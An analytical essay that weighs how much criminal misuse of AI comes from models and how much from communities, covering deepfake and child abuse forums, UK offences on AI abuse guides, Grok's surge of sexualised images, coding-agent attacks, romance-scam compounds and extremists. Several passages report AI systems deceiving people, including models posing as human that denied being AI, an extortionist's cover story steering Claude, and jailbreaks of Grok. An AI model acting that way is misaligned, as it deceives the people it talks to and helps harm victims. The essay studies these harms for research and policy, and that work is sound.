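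In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized domains that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). As a natural follow-up to MrDeepFakes, researchers could measure whether these sites' visitors stopped or went elsewhere, this time using comparison sections that also contain AI images.

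Minnesota has banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) says people should shun nudify apps and their users, but argues that the ban is so broad that it is almost certainly unconstitutional.

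## Child sexual abuse forums and the law against written guides

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover people who only write guides to making sexual deepfakes. British law is stricter about instructions for child sexual abuse. The Serious Crime Act 2015 made it an offence to possess written advice on abusing children, and in April 2026 Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which extends the offence to advice on making abuse images with AI. By then there was good evidence that members of dark-web forums, which require special software to reach, were teaching each other to make such images.

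### What forum members taught each other in 2023

Much of this evidence comes from Anglia Ruskin University. Davy and Lundrigan, in *Artificial intelligence-produced child sexual abuse material*, searched a text-only database of abuse forums for English-language mentions of AI during 2023. The search returned 19,951 results from ten forums, including 9,238 posts and 1,021 threads, and more than a third came from a single forum. Members of these forums wrote 719,358 posts in English that year, about 1.3% of which mentioned AI. The true share may be higher, because the search missed posts that named a program without calling it AI.

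The researchers then read 600 of the results. They do not say how they chose the 600, and they report themes instead of counts, so the study shows what kinds of teaching took place but not how common each was.

Members learned by reading guides and tutorials, asking experienced members where to begin, and asking for help when something went wrong. Beginners often approached people who had already posted AI images. One, who had thought of himself as fairly technical, said he had fallen behind and asked for help in very small steps. Less often, members asked each other for pictures of particular children.

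Some members who had taught themselves posted their results and what they had learned, and urged others to try. Other members thanked them warmly, and one called an experienced maker a "pioneer". According to Anglia Ruskin University's *AI-generated child abuse images are a growing threat*, members also called the makers "artists". In Akers's social learning theory, the thanks are reinforcement, and "artist" is a definition that presents a crime as skilled work.

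Some members, however, lost interest once they learned that an image was not real, and some questioned whether the forums should allow AI material at all. At least one forum nevertheless set up sections for it, as the administrators of the hacking forum Exploit.in later did for AI.

Davy and Lundrigan conclude that self-teaching appeared relatively easy. Their examples are more mixed, since several members were confused by the terminology, could not get software to run or were unhappy with the results. The researchers also conclude that encouragement appeared to work, but the member they quoted said only that he might try making images, and nobody checked whether he did.

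As on the carding forums, members were presumably already interested when they joined, but teaching may have affected what they did next. Some makers moved on to more extreme material, and others on the forums asked for more of it.

### Guides and adapted models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, began monitoring AI in early 2023. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the IWF discovered in March 2023 that members of dark-web forums had widely shared a guide to making abuse images with a mainstream image model. In May it found another guide, on adapting models with existing abuse material, a practice that exploits the children in that material again. Several shorter guides were also circulating.

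The IWF also identified an anonymous webpage with links to adapted models that could each reproduce the likeness of one of 128 named victims. According to the factsheet, offenders sell adapted models to each other at a significant profit, though it gives no prices or sales figures.

The contributions of the models and the community are unusually easy to separate in this case. Developers made the general models for other purposes, but gave them the ability to generate realistic pictures. Offenders worked out how to improve the results for abuse, wrote instructions and shared the altered models. Someone who downloads an adapted model benefits from its maker's know-how without having to learn it, and the same is true of the LoRAs that circulate on 4chan. A community can therefore keep spreading a practice after most of its members have stopped teaching it, as long as a few people continue to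 make and share files.

How many people used the guides or models is unknown. "Widely shared" could mean dozens of readers or thousands.

The factsheet also cites an assessment, not specific to AI, that networking between offenders almost certainly underpins the vast majority of online child sexual abuse offending. On some forums, members trade newly made abuse imagery for access to restricted sections, which gives them a motive to abuse children that image models do not provide.

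### What the image counts measure

The IWF's best-known figures are counts of images and videos, which say little about how anyone learned to make them.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| AI videos only | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI still images only | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | – |

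IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the 2025 total and its 14% rise on the previous year, and the 2024 totals in the table are calculated from these. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the still-image figures for 2025 and 2026. The 2025 stills and videos add up to 74 fewer than the total, presumably because the IWF revised its figures or counted them in slightly different ways.

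In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in six months than in the whole of 2025. That is true of still images, but 2025 was a low year for them, with about a third fewer than in 2024. Image models did not get worse in 2025, so the fall must have had another cause, such as makers switching to video or analysts by chance finding fewer large collections. The IWF can count only what it finds, so its figures leave out images that never leave their maker's computer.

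The number of reports grew much faster than the number of images and videos. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 193 reports for 2024 and 491 for 2025. If these reports cover the same material as the image and video totals, the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, which suggests that AI material was turning up in more places but in smaller amounts.

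The rise in videos is the best evidence here for the importance of model capability. The forums already existed in 2023, with willing teachers and members who hoped for better technology, yet the IWF found only 13 AI videos in 2024. It found 3,443 the next year, as the quality of AI video improved dramatically. Teaching alone could not have produced these videos with the earlier models. The figures don't show whether the people who made the videos belonged to a forum, so we can't tell from them whether communities determined who used the new capability.

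### Signs that people need less teaching

Newer tools may make guides less important. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that vibe coding and AI agents could lower the technical barriers for offenders. This forecast mainly concerns building and maintaining the websites and apps that spread the material.

There is more direct evidence that AI abuse material has moved beyond specialist forums. In 2025 the IWF also found it on AI companion sites, where people talk to simulated characters, and in adverts on mainstream social media. Someone could come across it there without knowing the forums exist.

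Children's own reports suggest the same. British under-18s made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. A person can fake such an image with a nudify app without needing a dark-web tutorial. However, the figures do not show who made the reported images or how, and some may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI.

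Offenders may still use forums to find an audience, though, even when the tools are easier to use. James Strahler, the Ohio man convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had many ready-made AI tools and still posted his images to an abuse website.

Researchers could check whether teaching has declined by repeating the Anglia Ruskin search for later years, much as they could repeat Hutchings and Holt's count of carding lessons.

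### The offence of possessing a manual

The Serious Crime Act 2015 made it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". Its definition of abuse covered making indecent photographs of children but not pseudo-photographs, which only appear to be photographs. Most AI abuse images probably fall into that category, so it was generally legal to possess instructions for making them, even though possessing the images themselves was illegal.

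Section 75 of the 2026 Act extends the offence to cover advice about creating child sexual abuse images, including pseudo-photographs and illegal drawings or animations. Section 76 creates a similar offence for Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years.

The Scottish text sets out what each side has to prove. The prosecution must show that the accused possessed an item containing such advice. An item is anything in which information is recorded, so saved messages from a mentor could count as well as a formal manual. The prosecution does not have to show that the accused followed the advice or intended to. The accused has a defence if they can prove one of three things:

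- they had a legitimate reason for possessing the item;
- they had not read, viewed or listened to it, and neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it contained;
- someone sent it to them unasked, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

Few laws target know-how as directly as the one against written guides. Its main practical advantage is that police can act against someone who is teaching or learning, even if they find no images. It may do less to deter forum members, because they already risk prison for the images.

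The law also cannot reach much of the relevant know-how, because it is not specifically about abuse. One forum member in the Anglia Ruskin study had learned from instructional videos on a mainstream site. A general tutorial on adapting image models teaches much the same technique as a criminal one, but nobody could sensibly ban it. The offence would not help against a tool so simple that its users need no instructions, either.

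### Adapted models and forum moderators

Section 72 creates a separate offence for tools. In England and Wales, it is illegal to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, a definition broad enough to include a LoRA. The maximum sentence is five years. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

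The prosecution has to prove what a tool was made or adapted for. A general image model was made for other purposes, and the factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The difficult cases will probably involve models altered to produce sexual images of any kind. Such a model may be just as useful to an offender as one built for abuse images, but its maker can say it was intended for pictures of adults.

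Someone who possesses or supplies an adapted model has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Internet services that host users' files are also protected if they did not know about the model and promptly removed it, or blocked access, once they did. The offence could therefore make adapted models harder to find on ordinary hosting sites, even if forum members continue to exchange them privately.

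Section 77 is aimed at the people who run the communities. It carries up to ten years in prison for anyone who provides, maintains or moderates an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse. Until now, prosecutors have mostly charged site moderators with offences involving indecent images.

### Whether the new offences are in force

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but these offences did not take effect that day. Section 255 leaves ministers to set the date by regulation, with separate powers for the Scottish offences and for Northern Ireland's offence on adapted models. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, the first regulations brought only part of the Act into force on 29 June. The guide mentions provisions on "intimate image generators", which are separate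 from the offence on child abuse models.

On 25 August, the official text still marked all the offences on AI guides, adapted models and moderators as not yet in force. In October, a government spokesperson described the adapted models as banned, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). The article includes no start date for the offence.

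The new offences do not apply to anything done before they take effect. Prosecutors can already charge people who make, possess or distribute AI abuse images, because older laws cover the images regardless of how they were made.

### Researchers and testers

A company risks committing a crime if it tests whether its model can produce abuse images, or how easily someone could adapt it to do so. The Act has no general defence for research. Its defences for possessing or making an adapted model cover work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, the functions of the intelligence services, and online safety work by or for the regulator Ofcom.

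The Act therefore also allows the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess such models for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what they can do. An academic who studies written guides in Scotland could rely on the broader defence of a legitimate reason, but one who wants to test an adapted model would need either official permission or to persuade a court that the work served to prevent or investigate crime.

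## Cases where the model supplied most of the ability

In January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, to alter photos of women by putting them in bikinis or removing their clothes, and Grok posted the altered pictures in public. Users needed only a photo and a sentence, whereas members of 4chan's deepfake threads needed a downloaded model, the right LoRA and often some help from an educator. This shows that AI misuse can spread without communities that teach it.

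### Grok in January 2026

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok posted on X, using data from a company that collects X posts. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025. In the next nine days, through 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

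To estimate how many of the images were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled this up to an estimated total of 3,002,712. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

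The three million includes men and children, and the Center counted anyone in swimwear or underwear. None of these estimates shows how many pictures were of real people who had not consented to the alteration. Some users presumably altered photos of themselves, as Musk did. The Center extrapolated its widely quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put this figure off by about a fifth in either direction, and age is hard to judge from an altered picture.

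Even the lowest estimate is very large by the standards of the older communities. Conger and colleagues note that MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. A sexual video and a picture of someone in a bikini are not equally harmful, but MrDeepFakes needed years and a group of practised makers to collect its videos.

Grok also made images on request, whereas requests nearly always failed in the 4chan threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied. On another 4chan board, victims shifted from celebrities to private individuals. *From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes this shift to lower technical barriers and to requests, which let people name targets from their own lives. On X, anyone could make such a request and get the picture from Grok, without having to interest a stranger in making it.

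### What users learned from each other

Other people still contributed to the surge, though not by teaching anyone a skill. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok had the ability months earlier. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a May 2025 article in which the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public. The tool may have improved between May and December, but an overnight improvement is very unlikely to explain a 14-fold surge.

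Every request after that also advertised the practice, because anyone who scrolled past one saw the wording and the result together and could copy the wording at once. In Rogers's terms, the tool was easy to use and free to try, and its results were highly observable. If Grok had answered in private from the start, it would have had the same ability, but the practice would probably have spread more slowly.

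This case counts against the theory that communities matter because they teach, and less strongly against the theory that people misuse AI because they see others doing it. However, the people copying each other on X were a crowd rather than a community, and most probably had no connection with any deepfake forum.

A more familiar kind of community formed around the content Grok refused to make. In January 2026, 404 Media described a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok.

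### After the restrictions

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The separate Grok app still let people generate images for free, as Bloomberg Government reported in *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Grok's public account then did not respond to most requests to put people in bikinis, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

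The restrictions reduced public posting of the images more than they reduced the tool's compliance with requests. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics looked at 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. Without a similar count from before the restrictions, this finding can't show whether people had moved there from X.

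Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok more directly, using photos of themselves and each other and often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The difference between the two rounds could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests.

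ChatGPT and Gemini can edit photos too, so Grok differed less in ability than in what xAI allowed people to do with it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. X had also published three annual risk assessments of its platform without mentioning Grok.

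In June, a WIRED investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok, and xAI removed the ones it was shown, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). By October, the British regulator Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

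### Attacks with coding agents

Hughes and colleagues, who found that AI gave novices on hacking forums little benefit, use Grok as an example to distinguish harms that a public model makes possible "out of the box" from those that require skilled people to adapt the model first. They write that the amount of adaptation needed affects which kinds of cybercrime AI might support. Coding agents, which write programs, run them and respond to the results, could reduce that amount.

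The best-known early case is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In 2026, Amazon described an attack on Fortinet firewalls. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including thefts by people it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it.

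| | Extortion, 2025 | Firewalls, early 2026 | ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | One operator | One person or a small group | Several loosely linked operators |
| Prior skill | Unclear, but had written methods | Limited | Mixed |
| Scale | At least 17 organisations in about a month | Over 600 devices in 55 countries in under six weeks | Several companies and thousands of their customers |
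| What the AI did | Found and entered systems, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | Helped at every stage | Nearly all the work in at least one theft |
| What went wrong | Some early attempts to avoid detection failed | Little success against well-defended systems | One operator exposed his own servers |
| Known community ties | None | None | A criminal collective, Telegram groups and a carding shop |

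The 2025 extortionist demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from most victims, and sometimes more. Claude helped choose the amounts by reading the victims' financial records. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a criminal team. It published the demands but did not report that anyone had paid.

This person does not look like a novice. They had given Claude a file of preferred methods, target priorities and steps to follow, and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic stresses that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions. But someone who can write such a file either has know-how or got it from somebody who does, and Anthropic's account does not indicate which.

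The firewall attacker is a better example of an unskilled person. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* describes a financially motivated Russian speaker who used several commercial AI services to apply well-known methods. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, told reporters that AI was "lowering the barrier to entry", according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls*.

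Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) explains that the attacker got into devices that their owners had left exposed with weak passwords, without using any newly discovered flaws. AI let one person try this all over the world. But forums had supplied scripts for this general kind of attack for years, and nobody knows how many of the 600-plus devices the same person could have reached with those scripts.

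By September 2026 Anthropic was making a much broader claim: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It pointed to a politically motivated hacker with stolen API keys and to financially motivated individuals acting separately. Each had sustained a campaign against several victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One ShinyHunters affiliate took login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

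Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra speed, scale and depth that AI gives an attacker, while most evaluators use it to mean the increase in a person's chance of success. By Anthropic's measure, a Russian espionage group whose members were already experts also gained a great deal. The cases are good evidence that AI multiplies what one attacker can do, but weaker evidence that it turns beginners into attackers, because Anthropic seldom knows what these people could do before they used AI.

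The affiliates still needed other people for some of the work. One French-speaking operator used AI to develop a shop for stolen card data, which he ran through Telegram. Claude could write the software, but the operator had to find customers. Anthropic notes that anyone can now download free agent software that reproduces much of the setup behind the state-backed campaign Anthropic exposed in November 2025. People who use this software don't need a mentor, but they depend on whoever built and shared it.

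### Which cases become public

Researchers could count Grok's pictures because the chatbot posted them publicly, but nobody outside the AI companies can draw a random sample of criminal conversations with Claude. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they would leave out a beginner who spent two weeks failing to break into any system.

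Each company also sees only its own part of a crime. A model provider can read what a user asked Claude but not the forum threads the user was reading, and a user who learned the trade from friends years ago has no reason to mention it. "None" in the last row of the table therefore means only that nobody has reported a tie. Forum researchers, in turn, can't see the user's conversation with the model.

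The companies have mixed motives, because describing what criminals did with an AI product embarrasses the company that made it but also shows that its investigators are good and its models powerful. Careless offenders are probably also easier to catch, which would make AI users look less skilled than they are on average. The companies' accounts also don't give the number of people who tried. AI made a large difference if one in ten novices who attempted something like the firewall attack succeeded, but very little if only one in 10,000 did.

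### Scam workers and their replacements

Some criminals learn from an employer rather than from a forum or a model. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court someone online for weeks and then talk them into a fake investment. Crime syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, largely with trafficked workers. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, 115 of them low-level workers, and five victims.

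The compounds give people with no experience scripts, detailed playbooks and weeks of training. A Malaysian worker described copying and pasting set dialogue and being taught how to give a target "emotional value". In a Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% found targets and built up trust, and senior staff then took over to extract the money. The 87% figure, the study's best-known number, describes only one division, and other compounds may organise the work differently.

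All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Managers in some operations handed out collections of prompts that had worked well. Nobody described a model running the whole trust-building stage alone, and trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

The researchers tested whether a model could carry out that stage. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app; 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. Volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy (p = 0.007), and one called its company "almost addictive".

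The percentages amount to ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. Because the same volunteers dealt with both partners, the gap in compliance can be checked with an exact McNemar test, which counts only those who obeyed one partner and not the other. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps. The humans were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice and a violent boss. The firmer result on trust shows that the AI did better than these recruits, but not that it would beat professionals.

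Safeguards were little obstacle. When the researchers told models from three companies to pose as a human, the models denied being AI every time they were asked. Three commercial filters also failed to identify any of 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and the only alarms they raised were false ones over innocent remarks. This is not very surprising, because a friendly chat about someone's day contains nothing to block.

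Gressel and colleagues based the agent's characters and daily plan on real scammers' playbooks. They also had to write software that delayed its replies, added typing mistakes and kept track of earlier conversations. The model replaced the staff who carry out the playbook, but the syndicate still had to write the playbook and take the money. Insiders considered taking the money too important to leave to software.

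For a syndicate, a model is mostly a substitute for workers. It could matter more to a lone fraudster who has never had any. With a stolen playbook and a capable agent, one person might run dozens of conversations at once. That person might also be able to afford a fake investment site, since a trafficking victim in Cambodia had heard that a copy cost a little over $200. The fraudster would still have to obtain the playbook and launder the proceeds.

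North Korea's remote workers are a similar case. They take jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities to earn money for the regime, and they once needed extensive technical training to keep those jobs. Anthropic's investigators found in 2025 that some appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or write a professional message without Claude. For these workers, the model had replaced much of the training, though the state presumably still supplied the identities and the organisation.

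### Extremists without a mentor

*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026), published in July by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), makes the most direct argument that a model can replace a mentor. Klempner observes that many more people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack than are able to, and that manuals alone have not closed this gap. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and motivation but still failed often because its members lacked tacit knowledge. Klempner argues that a chatbot bridges the gap because it can answer questions about a failure.

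This would matter most to people with nobody to ask. Klempner cites research on lone actors between 1990 and 2012 that described 52.9% of them as socially isolated. He adds a rule about perseverance: each time the effort doubles, about half of the would-be attackers give up. The number who persist is then inversely proportional to the effort,

persisting ∝ 1 / effort

so a model that cut the effort by a third would leave half as many again still trying. An attacker need not succeed at the first attempt if the model keeps him from giving up after it.

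The argument reverses Kenney's point about manuals, and I think it identifies the right mechanism. The evidence for it is thin. It comes from tests in February 2026 by Alice, a company that sells AI safety services and employs Klempner. Testers posed as lone individuals and talked to leading models, and specialists with doctorates judged some of the answers to be both dangerous and usable.

That shows the safeguards failed, but not that a novice would have succeeded, because nobody tried to carry out the instructions, as participants in a laboratory trial would. Beginners often can't tell a correct answer from a confidently stated mistake, as an expert can. Klempner also did not measure how much effort the models saved, so we can't use the rule about perseverance to estimate how many more people would persist. Someone with no friends nearby may also have many contacts online, especially now.

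### Whether agents have overtaken the forum evidence

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The forum posts that Hughes and colleagues analysed stop in July 2026, and many describe older models, so their findings may already be out of date.

The history of deepfakes supports that view. As the tools progressed from face-swap programs to nudify apps to Grok, they did more of the work that had required skill or a community's help. Hacking and fraud might change in the same way a few years later. Novices on the forums complained that they could not repair broken code, and an agent that tests and corrects its own work removes much of that problem.

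The path will probably be slower for hacking than for deepfakes, because a hacker has to get past defenders, who also have agents, and then turn what he has stolen into money. Someone making a deepfake faces neither obstacle, since nobody is trying to stop the software and the work is finished when the picture appears. The firewall attacker did badly against well-defended systems even with AI at every stage. Better agents will presumably reduce that weakness, but hackers will still need a money launderer they can trust.

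The other reason is access. None of the attacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic credits the extra safeguards on them, which may be right, but criminals also had little time to misuse Fable 5 before the period covered by the report ended in August. The model came out only on 9 June, according to Klempner, and went offline within days after a US government order.

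If the leading open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed models, people will be able to run agents as capable as those of late 2026 without any safeguards during 2027. Forum posts from the first half of 2026 are poor evidence about what novices will do with them. If a series of people with no skill, no borrowed methods and no criminal contacts broke into well-defended systems and got paid, that would be convincing evidence that hackers no longer need communities. The firewall attacker comes closest so far. He lacked skill and had no known contacts, but the systems he got into were poorly defended.

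## Separating the community's share from the model's share

Carders built an international trade without generative AI, and users of X altered millions of photos without anyone teaching them how. In most other cases, both a model and a community contributed. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is for each one's share. That evidence is often weaker than the evidence that the misuse happened.

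| Case | What the model supplied | What the community supplied | Skill the user needed | Evidence for the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carding before ChatGPT | Nothing | Guides, card data, escrow, partners | Moderate, and much of it for sale | Good on what carders taught, weak on how much it helped |
| Hacking on open forums | Faster coding | Ready-made scripts, advice, company | High for AI, low for scripts | Good up to 2025, weaker for 2026 |
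| Spam, bots and romance fraud | Text, pictures and voices in bulk | Ways to avoid bans and attract victims | Moderate | Fair, mostly from users' own accounts |
| Criminal chatbots | All of the ability | Packaging, adverts, jailbreaks | Low | Good on sellers, almost none on customers' results |
| Sexual deepfakes on 4chan | Image generation | Guides, LoRAs, help with failures | Moderate | Good on sharing, weak on whether teaching created makers |
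| Nudify apps on Reddit | Nearly everything | Referral links | Very low | Good on promotion, none on use |
| Child sexual abuse forums | Image and video generation | Guides, adapted models, praise | Moderate | Fair on the kinds of teaching, none on how common it was |
| Grok on X | Nearly everything | Examples to copy, an audience | Very low | Strong on volume, fair on causes |
| Attacks with coding agents | Much of the technical work | Partners and customers in some cases, unknown in others | Limited to expert | A few cases that companies chose to publish |
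| Romance-baiting compounds | Translation, polish, draft replies | Playbooks, training and laundering, all from an employer | Little at first | Good interviews, one small experiment |
| Extremists without a mentor | Dangerous answers to testers | Not examined | Unknown | Weak, because nobody tried to follow the answers |

### Where communities mattered most

Communities supplied the most know-how about AI where a model could do the central step but someone had to set it up first. Open-weight models generated the pictures on 4chan and the child abuse forums, but members relied on each other for guides, adapted models and troubleshooting. Communities taught the least where a single request produced the result, as with Grok and the nudify apps. Better models will probably reduce the community's role in deepfakes sooner than its role in fraud, because fraudsters still need people to launder the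 money.

Several cases don't fit neatly. Novices on the hacking forums had a model that could write code but gained little from it, because the forum already gave them scripts. The child abuse forums had willing teachers by 2023, but AI videos became common only in 2025, after video models had improved. X users didn't need to be taught anything, but Grok had the ability for months before Elon Musk's post set off the surge. The firewall attacker had limited skill and no known contacts, but still got into hundreds of poorly defended devices.

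Part of the pattern may also come from where people looked, because forum researchers mostly see the community and AI companies mostly see the model.

### Dividing the credit

Even someone who knows every success rate exactly may be unable to reduce a row of the table to percentages, such as 70% community and 30% model. Two examples with invented figures show why. The first involves a crime that takes a lot of know-how, and the second involves a model that is a nearly finished tool.

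| Help the novice has | Success rate, know-how crime (invented) | Success rate, finished tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 0% |
| Model only | 6% | 80% |
| Community only | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 40% | 85% |

For the know-how crime, the model raises the success rate by 4 percentage points for an isolated novice and by 20 for a forum member. The community raises it by 18 points for a novice without a model and by 34 for one with a model. Together they raise it by 38 points. Crediting each with every success that would not happen without it gives the model 20 points and the community 34, for a total of 54. That total is 16 points too high because it counts twice the successes that happen only when a novice has both.

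The same problem is more obvious in percentages. If people who have both kinds of help lost the model, half of their successes would disappear, compared with 85% if they lost the community instead. Both figures are correct even though they add up to 135%.

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. The Shapley method adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each contributor the average of what it adds. With two contributors there are only two orders:

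model = (4 + 20) / 2 = 12

community = (34 + 18) / 2 = 26

These add up to 38 points, with the 16 disputed points split equally. For the finished tool, the model adds 80 points if it comes first and 75 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 77.5 of the 85 points, and the community gets the other 7.5. The model's share is about nine-tenths for this crime, compared with about a third for the first.

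The strong version of the claim about communities can also hold for one crime but not another. It concerns people who all have the same model, so the relevant comparison is "model only" with "both". The gap is 34 points for the know-how crime and 5 points for the finished-tool crime.

The Shapley method always gives an answer, but the answer depends on choices that have nothing to do with the crime, such as how to count the contributors. Suppose a forum is useless unless it has both guides and mentoring. If these count as two contributors instead of one, the model's credit for the know-how crime falls from 12 points to 9.3, although no success rate has changed.

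The figure of 12 also reflects a hidden choice about the population. It equals the model's average uplift when exactly half of all novices belong to a forum, but if only one in ten does, the average uplift is 5.6 points. The credit assigned to a model could therefore rise or fall simply because people joined or left forums.

Which of them the model helps more also depends on the scale. The model raises the isolated novice's chance of success from 2% to 6% and the forum member's from 20% to 40%. The forum member gains five times as much in percentage points, but the novice gains more as a ratio, tripling rather than doubling. Percentage points are the better measure for counting victims, since 20 more successes per 100 attempts means 20 more crimes.

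It is more useful to ask how much misuse would fall if one particular thing changed. For someone deciding whether to act against a forum for the know-how crime, the relevant figure is the 34 points, not the Shapley figure of 26, because nearly everyone can already get some model. None of the studies behind the table measured all four success rates, but a controlled trial could measure them for a harmless substitute task.

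### The Bass model of adoption

Success rates also leave out how many people try. To estimate that, researchers need a model of how a practice spreads. Frank Bass published the best-known one in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products. He assumed that the timing of someone's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought the product.

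In its usual form, the Bass model is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of the population who have adopted, so 1 − F is the share who have not. The term in brackets is the rate at which the remaining people adopt. The number p stands for adoption without peers, for example after reading a news story or an advert, and q for adoption through peers. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the rate is 1% per period at the start and 21% once half the population has adopted, because there are then many more people to copy.

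If q is larger than p, new adoptions rise to a peak and then fall as the population runs out of people who have not adopted. The peak comes at

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows what happens when p or q changes. The last column gives the share of all eventual adopters who come in through the q term.

| p | q | Periods until the peak | Adoption rate at the peak, share of population per period | Adopters through peers |
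|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 10.5% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 5.5% | 85% |
| 0.005 | 0.4 | 10.8 | 10.3% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 21.0% | 91% |

Halving q delays the peak by more than five periods and cuts its height by almost half, while halving p delays the peak by less than two periods and hardly lowers it. With these numbers, reducing people's influence on each other would slow the spread of a practice much more than reducing how many people discover it alone. A value of 0.4 for q is typical of ordinary consumer products when a period is one year, but none of the studies of these communities estimated p or q for AI misuse.

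Everyone in the Bass model eventually adopts, so peer influence changes how quickly people adopt but not how many do in the end. In the first row, 91% of adopters come in through peers, but they would all eventually adopt without peers too. Without any peer influence, half the population would adopt after about 69 periods instead of 9. A delay that long might give companies and police time to respond.

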